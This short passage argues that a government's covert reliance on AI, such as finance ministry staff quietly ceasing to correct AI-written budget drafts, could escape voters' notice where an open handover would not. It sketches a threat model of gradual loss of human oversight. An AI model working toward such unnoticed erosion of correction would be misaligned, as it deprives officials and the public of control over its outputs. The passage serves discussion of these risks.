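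People could at least oppose an open handover to AI. Voters could vote out a government that announced AI would write its budget, but they might never find out if the finance ministry's staff stopped correcting the AI's drafts.
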